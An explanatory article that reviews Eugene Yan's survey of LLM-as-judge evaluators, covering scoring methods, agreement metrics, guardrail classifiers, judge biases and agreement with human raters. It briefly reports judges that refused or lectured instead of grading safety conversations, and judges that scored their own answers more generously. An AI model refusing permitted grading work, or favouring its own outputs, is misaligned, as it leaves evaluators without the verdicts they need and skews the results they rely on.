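# Eugene Yan on LLM-evaluators: the 2024 survey and the limits of LLM-as-judge

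## What an LLM-evaluator is and what Yan's survey recommends

An LLM-evaluator is a large language model (LLM) that grades the output of another language model. The practice is also called LLM-as-judge, and the grading model is called a judge. For example, a team with a summarisation feature might give a second model the source article and the summary and ask whether the article supports everything in the summary. Researchers use judges to compare models and generate training data, and companies use them to test a product before release and sometimes to block bad outputs afterwards.

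Eugene Yan, then an applied scientist at Amazon and now a member of technical staff at Anthropic, published *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, a review of the research on LLM judges, in August 2024. The survey covers 24 papers dated December 2022 to July 2024. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did most of the judging in them, alongside Claude, Gemini, Llama and Mistral models from the same years. All of those models are now old, so the scores are out of date, and Yan's advice on method has to be assessed by the reasons given for it.

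### Why developers turned to judges

ROUGE, long a standard metric for summaries, counts the words and word sequences that an output shares with a reference summary. Suppose the reference is "The company will not raise prices this year." A summary that drops "not" reverses the meaning but still shares seven of the eight words, while "Prices stay flat until January" is correct but shares only one word.

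In *Task-Specific LLM Evals that Do & Don't Work* (March 2024), Yan had already given up on such metrics for practical reasons. Someone has to write a reference for every test case, and the references may be poor. On two standard news datasets, researchers found that model-written summaries were better than the reference summaries, so closeness to the reference no longer indicated quality. In Yan's experience, good and bad outputs also scored too similarly for any cut-off to separate them. Overlap also misses the mistakes that matter to a particular product. hamel.dev's *Q* (2025) gives the example of a real-estate assistant that suggests unavailable showings.

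Human graders can catch such things, but Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe human evaluation as time-consuming and expensive to scale, because qualified evaluators are scarce and need training and coordination. For Shepherd, a critic model in Yan's survey, researchers paid $8 per annotated sample and ended up with 1,317 samples, so the usable labels alone cost more than $10,000. People also tire. In *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* (November 2025), Yan writes that human annotators can miss up to 50% of defects after looking at hundreds of samples.

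In March 2024, Yan dismissed G-Eval, a well-known method that used GPT-4 to judge summaries, as costly and prone to miss defects. Five months later, in the survey, Yan called LLM judges "a promising alternative", but with conditions.

### Baseline, scoring method and measure

Yan asks anyone who plans to use an LLM judge to consider what to compare it against, how it will score, and how to measure the judge's own performance.

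An LLM judge is usually compared with human annotators, and the aim is then for it to agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. A small model finetuned for one check (trained further on labelled examples of it) is harder to beat, because it answers in milliseconds and may already have good recall and precision. A judge that compares well with annotators can still be slower and more expensive than such a classifier, so a claim that a judge "works" means little until the reader knows the baseline.

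Yan distinguishes three scoring methods. In direct scoring, the judge sees one response and returns a verdict or a grade. A prompt might read: "Here are an article and a summary. Does the summary contain any claim that the article does not back up? Reply yes or no." The judge can also give a score from 1 to 5, on what is often called a Likert scale. Yan advises asking about one quality per prompt, and by November 2025 he had strengthened this advice into a warning against the "God Evaluator", a single prompt used to grade faithfulness, relevance, tone and several other qualities at once.

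Pairwise comparison gives the judge two responses to the same input. The prompt might be, "Here are an article and summaries A and B. Which is easier to read? Reply A, B or tie." A developer learns which version is better, but both may be bad.

Reference-based evaluation gives the judge a known good answer to compare against. A prompt might read, "Here are a question, the correct answer and a student's answer. Does the student's answer mean the same thing? Reply correct or incorrect." Yan calls this a more sophisticated form of fuzzy matching. The judge can accept a date in another format or a name without its middle initial, which exact string matching would reject. A reference is more an addition to the other two methods than a third method. Prometheus, for example, a finetuned judge in the survey, scores a single response directly, using a reference answer and a scoring guide. When the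 Prometheus researchers removed parts of their method one at a time, performance fell most without the reference, and Yan suspected that the model had mainly learned to match text against it.

To illustrate the measures, suppose human graders call 50 of 200 outputs defective. The judge flags 40 outputs, 30 of which are among those 50.

Recall is the share of real defects that the judge flags, here 30 of 50, or 0.60. Precision is the share of its flags that are real defects, here 30 of 40, or 0.75. Plain agreement is higher than either, at 85%, even though the judge missed 20 of the 50 defects, because it also counts the 140 good outputs that the judge and the humans labeled the same way, for a total of 170 matches in 200.

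Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would match if each flagged outputs at random but kept its own rate of flagging. Here the judge flags 20% of outputs and the humans 25%, so chance agreement is 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.65, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), about 0.57. A judge that passed everything would agree with the humans 75% of the time but have a kappa of 0. The standard for a good kappa is partly a matter of taste. Yan called 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" agreement in the survey and 0.4 to 0.6 "substantial" in November 2025.

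Rank correlation suits graded scores. It measures how similarly two raters order the same items, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Kendall's tau counts the pairs of items that both raters put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they order differently and, if there are no ties, divides the result by the total number of pairs. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks instead of raw scores.

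Yan distrusts rank correlations for two reasons. The first is that they ignore chance agreement, which is not quite right, since two raters who score at random have an expected rank correlation of 0. The second is much stronger. A developer can't tell from a correlation how many bad answers will get through. For example, a judge that scores every answer one point too high ranks them all perfectly, but still passes every answer that is one point below the pass mark. Yan therefore prefers yes-or-no judgments, which give recall and precision directly.

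### The decision tree

The survey closes with a short decision tree, which Yan admits may oversimplify. It starts with whether the task is objective or subjective. For objective criteria, such as factual accuracy, toxicity or whether a response followed instructions, Yan recommends direct scoring, because the better of two responses may still be defective and there is often no second response to compare. For subjective ones, such as tone, persuasiveness or writing style, he recommends pairwise comparison as more reliable, though the experiments behind that claim had mixed results for factual consistency.

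For direct scoring, the next question is whether the judgment can be binary. If it can, Yan recommends measuring the judge with recall and precision, or with kappa. If it needs a scale, Yan suggests Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau. For pairwise comparison, Yan suggests kappa, with recall or precision only if the team trusts its human labels. All these metrics require outputs labelled by hand, a condition that Yan made central to the 2025 essay *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product*.

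Yan simplified the decision tree in November 2025, dropping the rating scale. Objective criteria now get pass or fail, and subjective ones get win, lose or tie. Annotators could not agree on the difference between a 3 and a 4, even with detailed instructions. Managers asked for fine-grained scores so that they could move the pass mark later, but in Yan's experience "exactly zero of them actually do this".

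The last branch concerns where the judge will run. During development, a team grades perhaps a few hundred outputs at a time and can wait for the results. Yan advises prompting a large model through an API in this case, with a few worked examples and step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. A guardrail, a check that runs in production and can block an output, has to keep up with live traffic. Yan suggests finetuning a small classifier or a reward model for this purpose.

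The tree has no branch for reference-based evaluation. *What We Learned From A Year of Building With LLMs*, a June 2024 conference talk by Yan, Husain and colleagues, gives a rule for it. A check that needs an ideal answer for each input cannot run on new outputs, because nobody has written that answer yet, but a check that compares a summary with its source document can, so it can be used in testing and then as a guardrail.

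### Small classifiers as guardrails

The obvious argument for the small model is speed. In the same talk, Yan estimated that a judge that reasons step by step takes five to eight seconds per request, while a classifier or reward model takes roughly ten milliseconds. Yan named no model or hardware, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful, but a gap of several hundred times is enough to decide the choice for many live products.

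Yan's March 2024 post describes how to use a natural language inference model to check a summary for factual consistency. This small model takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The developer enters the source document as the first text and the summary as the second, discards the "neither" score, rescales the other two to sum to one, and treats the contradiction score as the probability of a defect. Yan estimates that training the model on a few hundred labelled examples from the product is enough for it to detect obvious errors, and that a thousand or more may make it good enough to block outputs. Public datasets can replace some of that labelling.

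Yan tried this on a public benchmark of factual errors in summaries. He measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a random defect gets a higher score than a random good output, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Finetuning on that benchmark and one other raised ROC-AUC from 0.56 to 0.85. But some of the training data came from the same benchmark as the test, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier would do on a different kind of summary.

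For subjective qualities the small model is usually a reward model, which learns from pairs of responses but scores one response at a time. Training minimises −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)), where r is the model's score and σ maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's. Scoring one response at a time gets around a gap in the tree, since pairwise comparison can't be used to monitor a live product that produces only one response.

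Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) documented a drawback of finetuning in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, which Yan's survey covers. They ran four openly available judges on each other's tests. Each judge was a Llama-family model of 7 or 13 billion parameters, finetuned for grading. They also used LLMBar, a benchmark whose adversarial sets pair a correct answer with a wrong one that is more fluent or more verbose. The conference version, published under the same title by Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025), reports the same scores for these judges.

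| Judge | Finetuned to grade | Accuracy on PandaLM's pairs (human labels) | Correlation with GPT-4's marks on Prometheus's test | Accuracy on LLMBar's adversarial sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | pairs | 68% | 0.40 | 23–47% |
| PandaLM | pairs | 69% | 0.42 | 17–43% |
| Auto-J | pairs and single responses | 72% | 0.61 | 21–47% |
| Prometheus | single responses | 29% | 0.86 | 17–33% |
| GPT-4 (prompted) | – | 76% | 0.74 | 64–77% |

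Prometheus beat GPT-4 at the task it was trained for but did very poorly when comparing pairs of responses. Having it score each response separately and then comparing the scores raised its result only to 45%. On every adversarial set in LLMBar, all four finetuned judges scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. To score so far below chance, they must have systematically preferred the polished wrong answer.

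When Huang and colleagues rewrote the prompts to ask about one specific quality, the scores of Auto-J and Prometheus hardly changed on most tests, and JudgeLM and PandaLM answered without reasoning first even when the prompt required it. They concluded that finetuning had turned general language models into classifiers for one task. To check this, they trained DeBERTa, a classifier 20 times smaller than a 7-billion-parameter judge, on the same data. It scored 81% on JudgeLM's test against 82% for the large model, but fell well behind on Auto-J's test, possibly because many inputs there were too long for it.

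These findings don't undermine Yan's advice about guardrails. A guardrail is used for one fixed check, so a team loses little if its model is useless for anything else, and the DeBERTa result suggests that the model need not be large. The LLMBar scores are more troubling, because DeBERTa also fell below chance on three of the four adversarial sets. A team that finetunes a guardrail should test it on defective outputs that are well written. Huang and colleagues also tried a compromise in 2024, using the finetuned judge for cases where its confidence was high and GPT-4 for the rest. This matched GPT-4's accuracy at half the API cost.

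Finetuned judges have become more popular since. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) write that they are often preferred to prompting a frontier model because they perform better at smaller sizes and resist common biases better. To test how long such a judge stays accurate, they trained three models to pick the correct one of two answers, using answers from older, weaker models, and then tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On competition mathematics, every judge got worse. Retraining on the newer answers improved the judges' accuracy on them, so stale training data explains at least part of the drop, though stronger models may also make subtler mistakes. All the judges also did somewhat worse on questions they had not seen in training. A team that finetunes its guardrail should therefore expect to label new data and retrain whenever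 it changes the model behind the product.

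## Pairwise comparison, direct scoring and the biases of judges

Yan's rule assigns direct scoring to objective qualities and pairwise comparison to subjective ones. The first half follows logically, because the better of two responses can still be wrong. If an airline's assistant drafts two replies about a refund, one with two invented policies and the other with one, a pairwise judge can correctly pick the second, but the customer still reads a false policy. The second half is an empirical claim that comparison is more reliable for qualities such as tone or coherence, and the evidence for it is less clear-cut.

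### Does comparison agree better with people?

In *Aligning with Human Judgement*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) first tried to correct direct scoring. LLM judges spread their scores differently from people, so the researchers rescaled the judges' scores to match the human spread. The average error fell from 1.62 to 1.16 points on a set of stories but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on a set of news summaries. They concluded that LLM judges apply different standards from people, and that asking the judges only which text is better might narrow the gap.

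They then had four models rank texts, once by scoring each text and once by comparing pairs. The comparisons followed a merge sort, in which the judge picks the better of the top texts from two sorted lists, the winner moves to a merged list, and this repeats until one ranking remains. A more careful version keeps several possible rankings when the judge is unsure. The table shows that version's Spearman correlations with human ratings on SummEval, a standard set of news summaries.

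| Quality | GPT-3.5-turbo, scoring | GPT-3.5-turbo, comparing | GPT-4-turbo, scoring | GPT-4-turbo, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Fluency | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Relevance | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Factual consistency | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Over eleven such tests on three datasets, GPT-4-turbo gained about 0.07 on average from comparing and never did worse. Factual consistency is the exception in the table, and Yan suspected that this was because it is more objective than the other qualities. Liu and colleagues give the simpler explanation that people had rated most of the summaries equally on consistency. 86.7% had the top mark, so two summaries picked at random would both have it about three times in four. The method did not allow ties, so the judge was mostly ranking summaries that people had not distinguished. The two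 explanations are hard to separate, because a quality that most outputs pass will always produce many equal marks.

Comparison didn't always help with subjective qualities either. The study's two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama-2 7B, did worse when they compared stories for complexity, possibly because two stories made the prompt too long or the models favoured length. Comparison also takes more calls. Scoring 16 summaries takes 16 calls, while a merge sort can take 49 and comparing every pair in both orders takes 240.

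The wording of the instruction matters too. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Fairer Preferences Elicit Improved Human-Aligned Large Language Model Judgments*, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase a comparison instruction without changing its meaning, and gave the versions to Llama-3 8B. Some versions pushed the model towards answer A and others towards B, and the more lopsided its choices, the less it agreed with people. If the better answer is equally likely to be in either place, an unbiased judge should choose A about half the time. The researchers therefore searched for the paraphrase with the most even split, which takes no human labels. (An even split proves little by itself, since a coin also achieves one.)

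The search raised the average correlation between pairwise comparison and human ratings from 0.18 to 0.35 for Mistral 7B and from 0.35 to 0.45 for Llama-3 8B. Direct scoring had reached 0.27 and 0.35 without any search, so comparison gave these small models no advantage with an ordinary prompt.

### The bias tests of 2023

Yan's discussion of judges' biases relies on experiments by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). To test position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 questions in MT-bench twice. The questions cover subjects from writing to maths. The two answers to a question were usually very similar, and each judge compared every pair in both orders. To test verbosity bias, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and inserted the reworded list before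 the original one. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer | Preferred the padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 91.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 8.7% |

For these two biases, Yan quotes only the figures for Claude-v1 (70%, where the table has 75%) and GPT-3.5, and leaves out GPT-4, which did much better. The padding misled GPT-4 in only 2 of 23 cases. Swapping the order of the answers still changed its verdict in 35% of pairs, though the test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, its verdict stayed the same in 98.8% of cases.

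Position bias also varied by subject. Verdicts stayed the same when the answers were swapped on 86% of maths and coding questions, but on only 42% of writing questions and 36% of humanities questions. This is a problem for Yan's rule, because position bias was worst on the open-ended material for which Yan recommends pairwise comparison.

To check for self-preference, Zheng and colleagues compared each model's win rate under a given LLM judge with its win rate under human judges. GPT-4 favoured itself with a 10% higher win rate, and Claude-v1 favoured itself with a 25% higher one. Yan lists self-preference as a third bias, but Zheng and colleagues wrote that their study "cannot determine" whether it exists, because they had little data, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also favoured some other models. A controlled test would require rewriting an answer in another model's style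 without changing its quality, which is difficult.

### Bias in newer judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 on MT-bench answers from different models. It measured how far the share of wins for the answer shown first, across both orders, was from one half. The difference was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B, which picked the answer in one position about 69% of the time.

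This measure misses errors that cancel out. A judge scores zero if it wrongly favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in equally many others. Norman and colleagues also counted how often verdicts flipped when the order of the answers changed. Across 16 judges, the median flip rate was 9% on MT-bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set, so position bias also affects questions with objectively correct answers, which JudgeBench uses. The researchers had turned off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4, and those models might do better with it on.

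Rerunning the same prompt does not expose position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges but gave almost identical verdicts on every run.

A team also cannot look up the direction of a judge's bias and correct for it. *BayesJudge* (2026) had judges compare SummEval summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of them, and whichever came first both times in only one. Norman and colleagues had found only a slight bias in the same model on MT-bench. GPT-4o-mini also leaned heavily towards the second summary in *BayesJudge*, but it mostly preferred the first response on 21 of the 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026).

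*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on pairs of identical answers and concluded that position bias is now negligible. But Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that their judges, too, always declared a tie between identical answers, but were strongly biased when the answers differed slightly.

Studies disagree on whether judges favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between a judge's verdicts and the difference in length (below 0.011 for all 21 judges). Soumik expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length, so that an unbiased judge should declare a tie. He scored each judge by subtracting the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, although both had looked unbiased in Norman and colleagues' study. GPT-4o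 was near zero, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer. Soumik's controlled pairs are the better test, because ordinary answers differ in many ways besides length. Norman and colleagues themselves warn against treating the problem as solved.

Formatting had a larger effect than length. When Soumik gave the five judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown with headings and bullet points, four strongly preferred the markdown, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

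### Order swapping

Yan recommends running every comparison twice to counter position bias. For example, a team testing whether a new prompt makes its support emails friendlier would run each comparison between the old and new emails twice.

1. The team puts the old email first, inside a tag named "control", and the new email second, inside a tag named "treatment". The judge picks "treatment", so the new email wins.
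2. The team swaps the emails but leaves the tags where they are, so the new email now comes first, under "control". It runs the judge again.
3. If the judge picks "control", the new email has won twice and the team records a win. If the judge picks "treatment" again, the verdict has flipped to the old email and the team records a tie.

Because the tags stay in place, the procedure also detects a preference for a label, which matters for some judges. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the two assistants in their prompt, Claude-v1's consistency rose from 24% to 56%. They used the same rule for flipped verdicts, and noted that a large test can instead assign the order at random so that the bias averages out.

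Swapping improves judgments. When Zhou and colleagues averaged Llama-3 8B's preferences over both orders, its average correlation with human ratings on one set of summaries rose from 0.48 to 0.61, a bigger gain than rewording alone produced. On another dataset, however, the correlation still ranged from 0.26 to 0.43 depending on the paraphrase. Soumik found that swapping alone raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 percentage points. Swapping combined with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning added 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no significant gain.

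Yan counts a flipped verdict as a tie because the outputs are "perhaps too similar to distinguish", but sometimes the judge can tell them apart. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between an original research design and a version with a planted flaw. In 92% of the cases where Claude Opus 4.6 chose the original in one order and the flawed version in the other, its explanation of the correct choice had identified the flaw. A team that records every flip as a tie can therefore miss serious differences, and would do well to read some of the flipped pairs.

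Swapping also can't remove a preference for length or formatting, because that preference follows the text into either position.

### A panel of smaller judges

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) replaces one large judge with a panel of three smaller ones from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Each judge scores an answer separately. The panel then takes a vote on right-or-wrong questions and averages the scores on graded ones. At the time, the panel cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo at $10 and $30.

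On three sets of factual questions, where the judges had a reference answer, the panel's kappa with human graders was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, against 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. The panel's best single member scored 0.75, 0.90 and 0.87, so most of the gain came from the choice of judges rather than from pooling them. Pooling helped more in ranking chatbots by popular preference, where the panel's Kendall's tau was 0.78, against 0.73 for its best member and 0.67 for GPT-4.

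On the first question set, GPT-4 did worse than even a program that checked whether the reference answer appeared in the response. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was over-reasoning, using background knowledge when it only had to check whether two answers matched. An instruction not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.63 to 0.73 but badly hurt GPT-3.5's performance, so a prompt tuned on one judge may not suit another.

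The panel was also meant to dilute self-preference. On one set of questions, each model on the panel judged its own answers more generously than the other judges did. This is stronger evidence of self-preference than the 2023 win rates, because human graders had marked the same answers right or wrong. But a panel can only dilute biases that its members don't share. Judges from Google, Anthropic and Meta all favoured Markdown, so a panel of those three would probably favour it too.

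### Pass or fail instead of 1 to 5

Annotators disagree over rating scales, and Yan infers that an LLM judge is unlikely to apply a rubric consistently if people can't. With pass/fail labels, the team has to decide where the boundary lies and can easily combine separate checks, for example by passing an output only if it passes all of them. Yan allows ties in comparisons because forcing annotators to choose between near-identical outputs adds noise.

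Later work gives some support to this distrust of scales. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 used only about 20 different values when scoring answers from 0 to 100. Scales also bring back position bias in another form, because a prompt has to list the possible scores in some order. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) reports that none of the corrections it tested eliminated position bias when models sorted items into ordered categories. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) rotates the list so that every score appears equally often in each place, which multiplies the number of model calls.

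Yan also says that binary outputs improve a judge's performance, but offers no experiment to show it. Binary labels don't distinguish between two outputs that both pass, even if users would clearly prefer one.

### The dispute over comparison

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) challenge pairwise judging most directly in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. They recorded which of two MT-bench answers a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with its facts and errors unchanged. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers, but in 9% when it scored each one separately from 1 to 7. The pairwise verdicts already combined both answer orders, so swapping the order did not prevent these flips.

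In a second experiment, both answers in each pair followed all the formatting instructions, which a program could check. Judges that scored each answer separately gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of these pairs, while pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, even though the prompt allowed ties.

The study used only open models as judges, four from the Llama and Qwen families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The MT-bench answers had no correct ranking, so a flipped preference there shows that the judge is sensitive to tone, but not necessarily that it made a mistake. If the criterion is persuasiveness, a more assertive answer may be better. The second experiment is less ambiguous, but it tests instruction-following, for which Yan recommends direct scoring rather than pairwise comparison.

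A judge's reluctance to declare a tie can also be useful. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, researchers had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers, both by scoring each answer separately and by comparing the two directly. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores were equal although one answer was better. Direct comparison produced a winner in 97.9% of those pairs, with 78.5% accuracy. Comparison therefore helps when scores are too coarse to show a real difference, but it misleads when the answers are equally good.

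Direct scoring can also do well on qualities that people normally judge by comparison. On one dataset in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), direct scores from Qwen-2.5-72B correlated at 0.91 with a ranking built from human comparisons, while experts' direct scores correlated at 0.85.

Yan's rule holds for objective checks but is too broad for subjective qualities, where the decision a team faces is a better guide to the choice of method than the kind of quality being judged. A team choosing between two versions of a prompt can compare their outputs, provided it swaps the order, allows ties and formats both the same way. A team deciding whether a single reply is too rude to send needs a pass mark, even though rudeness is subjective.

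## How far judges agree with human raters

The most favourable comparison between LLM judges and human raters in Yan's survey comes from the same 2023 study as the bias tests. Zheng and colleagues had six chatbots, ranging from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, answer the 80 MT-bench questions and a follow-up to each. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a verdict that flipped as a tie. They then measured how often GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen person, and how often two randomly chosen people agreed with each other. The table gives the results for the first questions.

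| Votes counted | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Two random guessers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |

On the follow-up questions GPT-4's figures were the same, while two people agreed 82% and 67% of the time.

Yan quotes the figures without ties and warns that they may be high because they ignore chance agreement. If the last column serves as the chance level in the kappa formula, GPT-4's 85% becomes 0.70 and its 66% becomes 0.49, compared with 0.62 and 0.45 between two people. Chance agreement therefore inflates the figures, but GPT-4's are still higher after the correction.

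Leaving out ties is a bigger problem. It discards 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people, including those where GPT-4 gave inconsistent verdicts when the order of the answers changed. The effect is clearest on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on answers from anonymous chatbots. Without ties, GPT-3.5 agreed with the voters 83% of the time, almost as often as GPT-4 (87%). With ties included, the figures fall to 54% for GPT-3.5 and 64% for GPT-4.

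The rate at which humans agree with each other is also easier for a judge to match than it seems. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues therefore also calculated how often individuals agreed with the majority, which is the highest agreement any judge could achieve. It was 90% when ties were excluded and 81% when they were included, so GPT-4 was close to the maximum without ties but well below it with them.

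Agreement also rose with the gap between the chatbots, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. A team comparing two versions of one prompt will probably see agreement near the lower end of that range.

When people disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgment. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some may have been right to change their minds, but *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) warns of a "rubber-stamp effect", in which people trust a model's labels without checking them.

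### Less favourable results

People often disagree about MT-bench answers, so it is hard to tell a judge's mistake from a difference in taste. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Judging the Judges* (Soumik's later paper has the same title) by choosing a task on which people almost always agree. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and each judge marked the answers correct or incorrect using reference answers.

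Yan reports figures from the first version of the paper, where kappa with human raters was 0.84 for GPT-4 and 0.79 for Llama-3 70B, compared with 0.97 between people. A later version uses a similar measure, Scott's pi, instead of kappa. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.87, Llama-3 70B scored 0.88 and people scored 0.96. Unlike kappa, pi calculates chance agreement from the two raters' pooled rate of marking answers correct, so a judge that is more lenient than people scores lower on pi than on kappa. The two measures are close when the raters' rates are similar. For example, both are 0.57 for the judge in the first section that flagged 40 of 200 outputs.

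GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that gave only part of the right answer, such as "Edward" for "Edward VI". Most judges also tended to mark an answer correct when in doubt. The task was among the easiest for a judge, which only had to compare a short answer with a reference.

Results vary much more across tasks. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-labelled items. GPT-4o had an average kappa of 0.28 on tasks with categories and an average Spearman's rho of 0.50 on tasks with graded scores. The table gives some of its results. The human ceiling is the agreement between one human rater and the combined judgment of all the raters.

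| Material judged | Measure | GPT-4o | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Chatbot replies (Topical Chat) | kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-990) | kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Recipes | rho | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | rho | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| English–German translations (WMT 2020) | rho | 0.63 | 0.81 |

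GPT-4o did as well as a human rater on some tasks and was useless on others. How hard a task is for people doesn't fully explain the difference. On the safety conversations, GPT-4o disagreed with people more often than it would have by chance. Bavaresco and colleagues attribute the poor safety results partly to the models' safety training, which made some of them refuse or explain instead of giving a verdict.

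On graded tasks, every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. The researchers suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, but call this speculative. Yan concludes that studies with non-expert raters may overstate how good LLM judges are. This applies to some extent to MT-bench, where the "experts" were mostly graduate students whom Zheng and colleagues considered more skilled than ordinary crowd workers. Models also agreed with people more on human writing than on machine output, which is what an LLM judge normally grades.

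Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, tested judges with planted errors instead of human ratings. GPT-4 Turbo wrote answers and then added specified kinds of errors, such as changing 1987 to 1887, misspelling a word or using the wrong formula. People checked every altered answer and kept it as a flawed answer only if it deserved a lower score. This left 1,884 flawed answers, plus 516 altered answers that deserved the same score as the original.

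The five judges missed the drop in quality more than half the time on average. Yan reports that GPT-4 Turbo, the best of them, failed to give the flawed answer a lower score in over 50% of cases for long-form writing, factual accuracy and instruction-following, and in over 20% for reasoning. Sometimes a judge described the error in its explanation but still gave the same score. Judges did better when they had a reference answer. A plain request for an explanation and a score worked better than a detailed rubric.

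Planted errors may exaggerate the problem. In November 2025, Yan advised against relying on synthetic defects because they tend to be more obvious or more subtle than the errors in real products. A single misspelling in a long essay may also be too small to change a score on a coarse scale, even if it deserves a penalty. But GPT-5 also often gave equal scores to answers of different quality in the 2026 study described in the previous section, so the problem is not limited to older models.

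### Missed defects

Yan's main concern is that judges miss defects. The clearest evidence in the survey comes from *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (Luo, Xie and Ananiadou, 2023), which tested whether GPT-3.5 could tell if summaries were consistent with their source articles. GPT-3.5 recognised more than 95% of the consistent summaries in five of the six datasets. Yan estimates that it caught only 30% to 60% of the inconsistent ones.

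The actual range was probably wider. Luo and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of consistent summaries recognised and the share of inconsistent ones caught. GPT-3.5 scored 83.3% on SummEval, so it must have caught at least 66.6% of the inconsistent summaries there, even if it recognised every consistent one. On another dataset, Polytope, it scored 61.4%. If Polytope was one of the five datasets where it recognised over 95% of the consistent summaries, GPT-3.5 caught less than 28% of the inconsistent ones.

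The 95% figure is recall, the share of good summaries that the judge passed, though Yan describes it as "high precision for good summaries". Precision would be the share of passed summaries that were good, and the two can differ greatly. Only 6.6% of the Polytope summaries were consistent, so with the error rates above, about 8% of the summaries that GPT-3.5 passed would have been good.

Luo and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 relied on similar wording to judge whether a summary was consistent with its article. One article reported that people on welfare payments provided half of a rental company's income. GPT-3.5 called a summary consistent even though it left out "half of", which implied that they provided all of it. When it was given the same summary alongside a correct one, it chose the correct one and explained what the other had left out. Across 373 such pairs, it picked the consistent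 summary 85.2% of the time, slightly more often than people did (83.9%). Comparison can therefore help a judge detect factual errors too, but Yan points out that a product that already had a correct summary wouldn't need to check another one.

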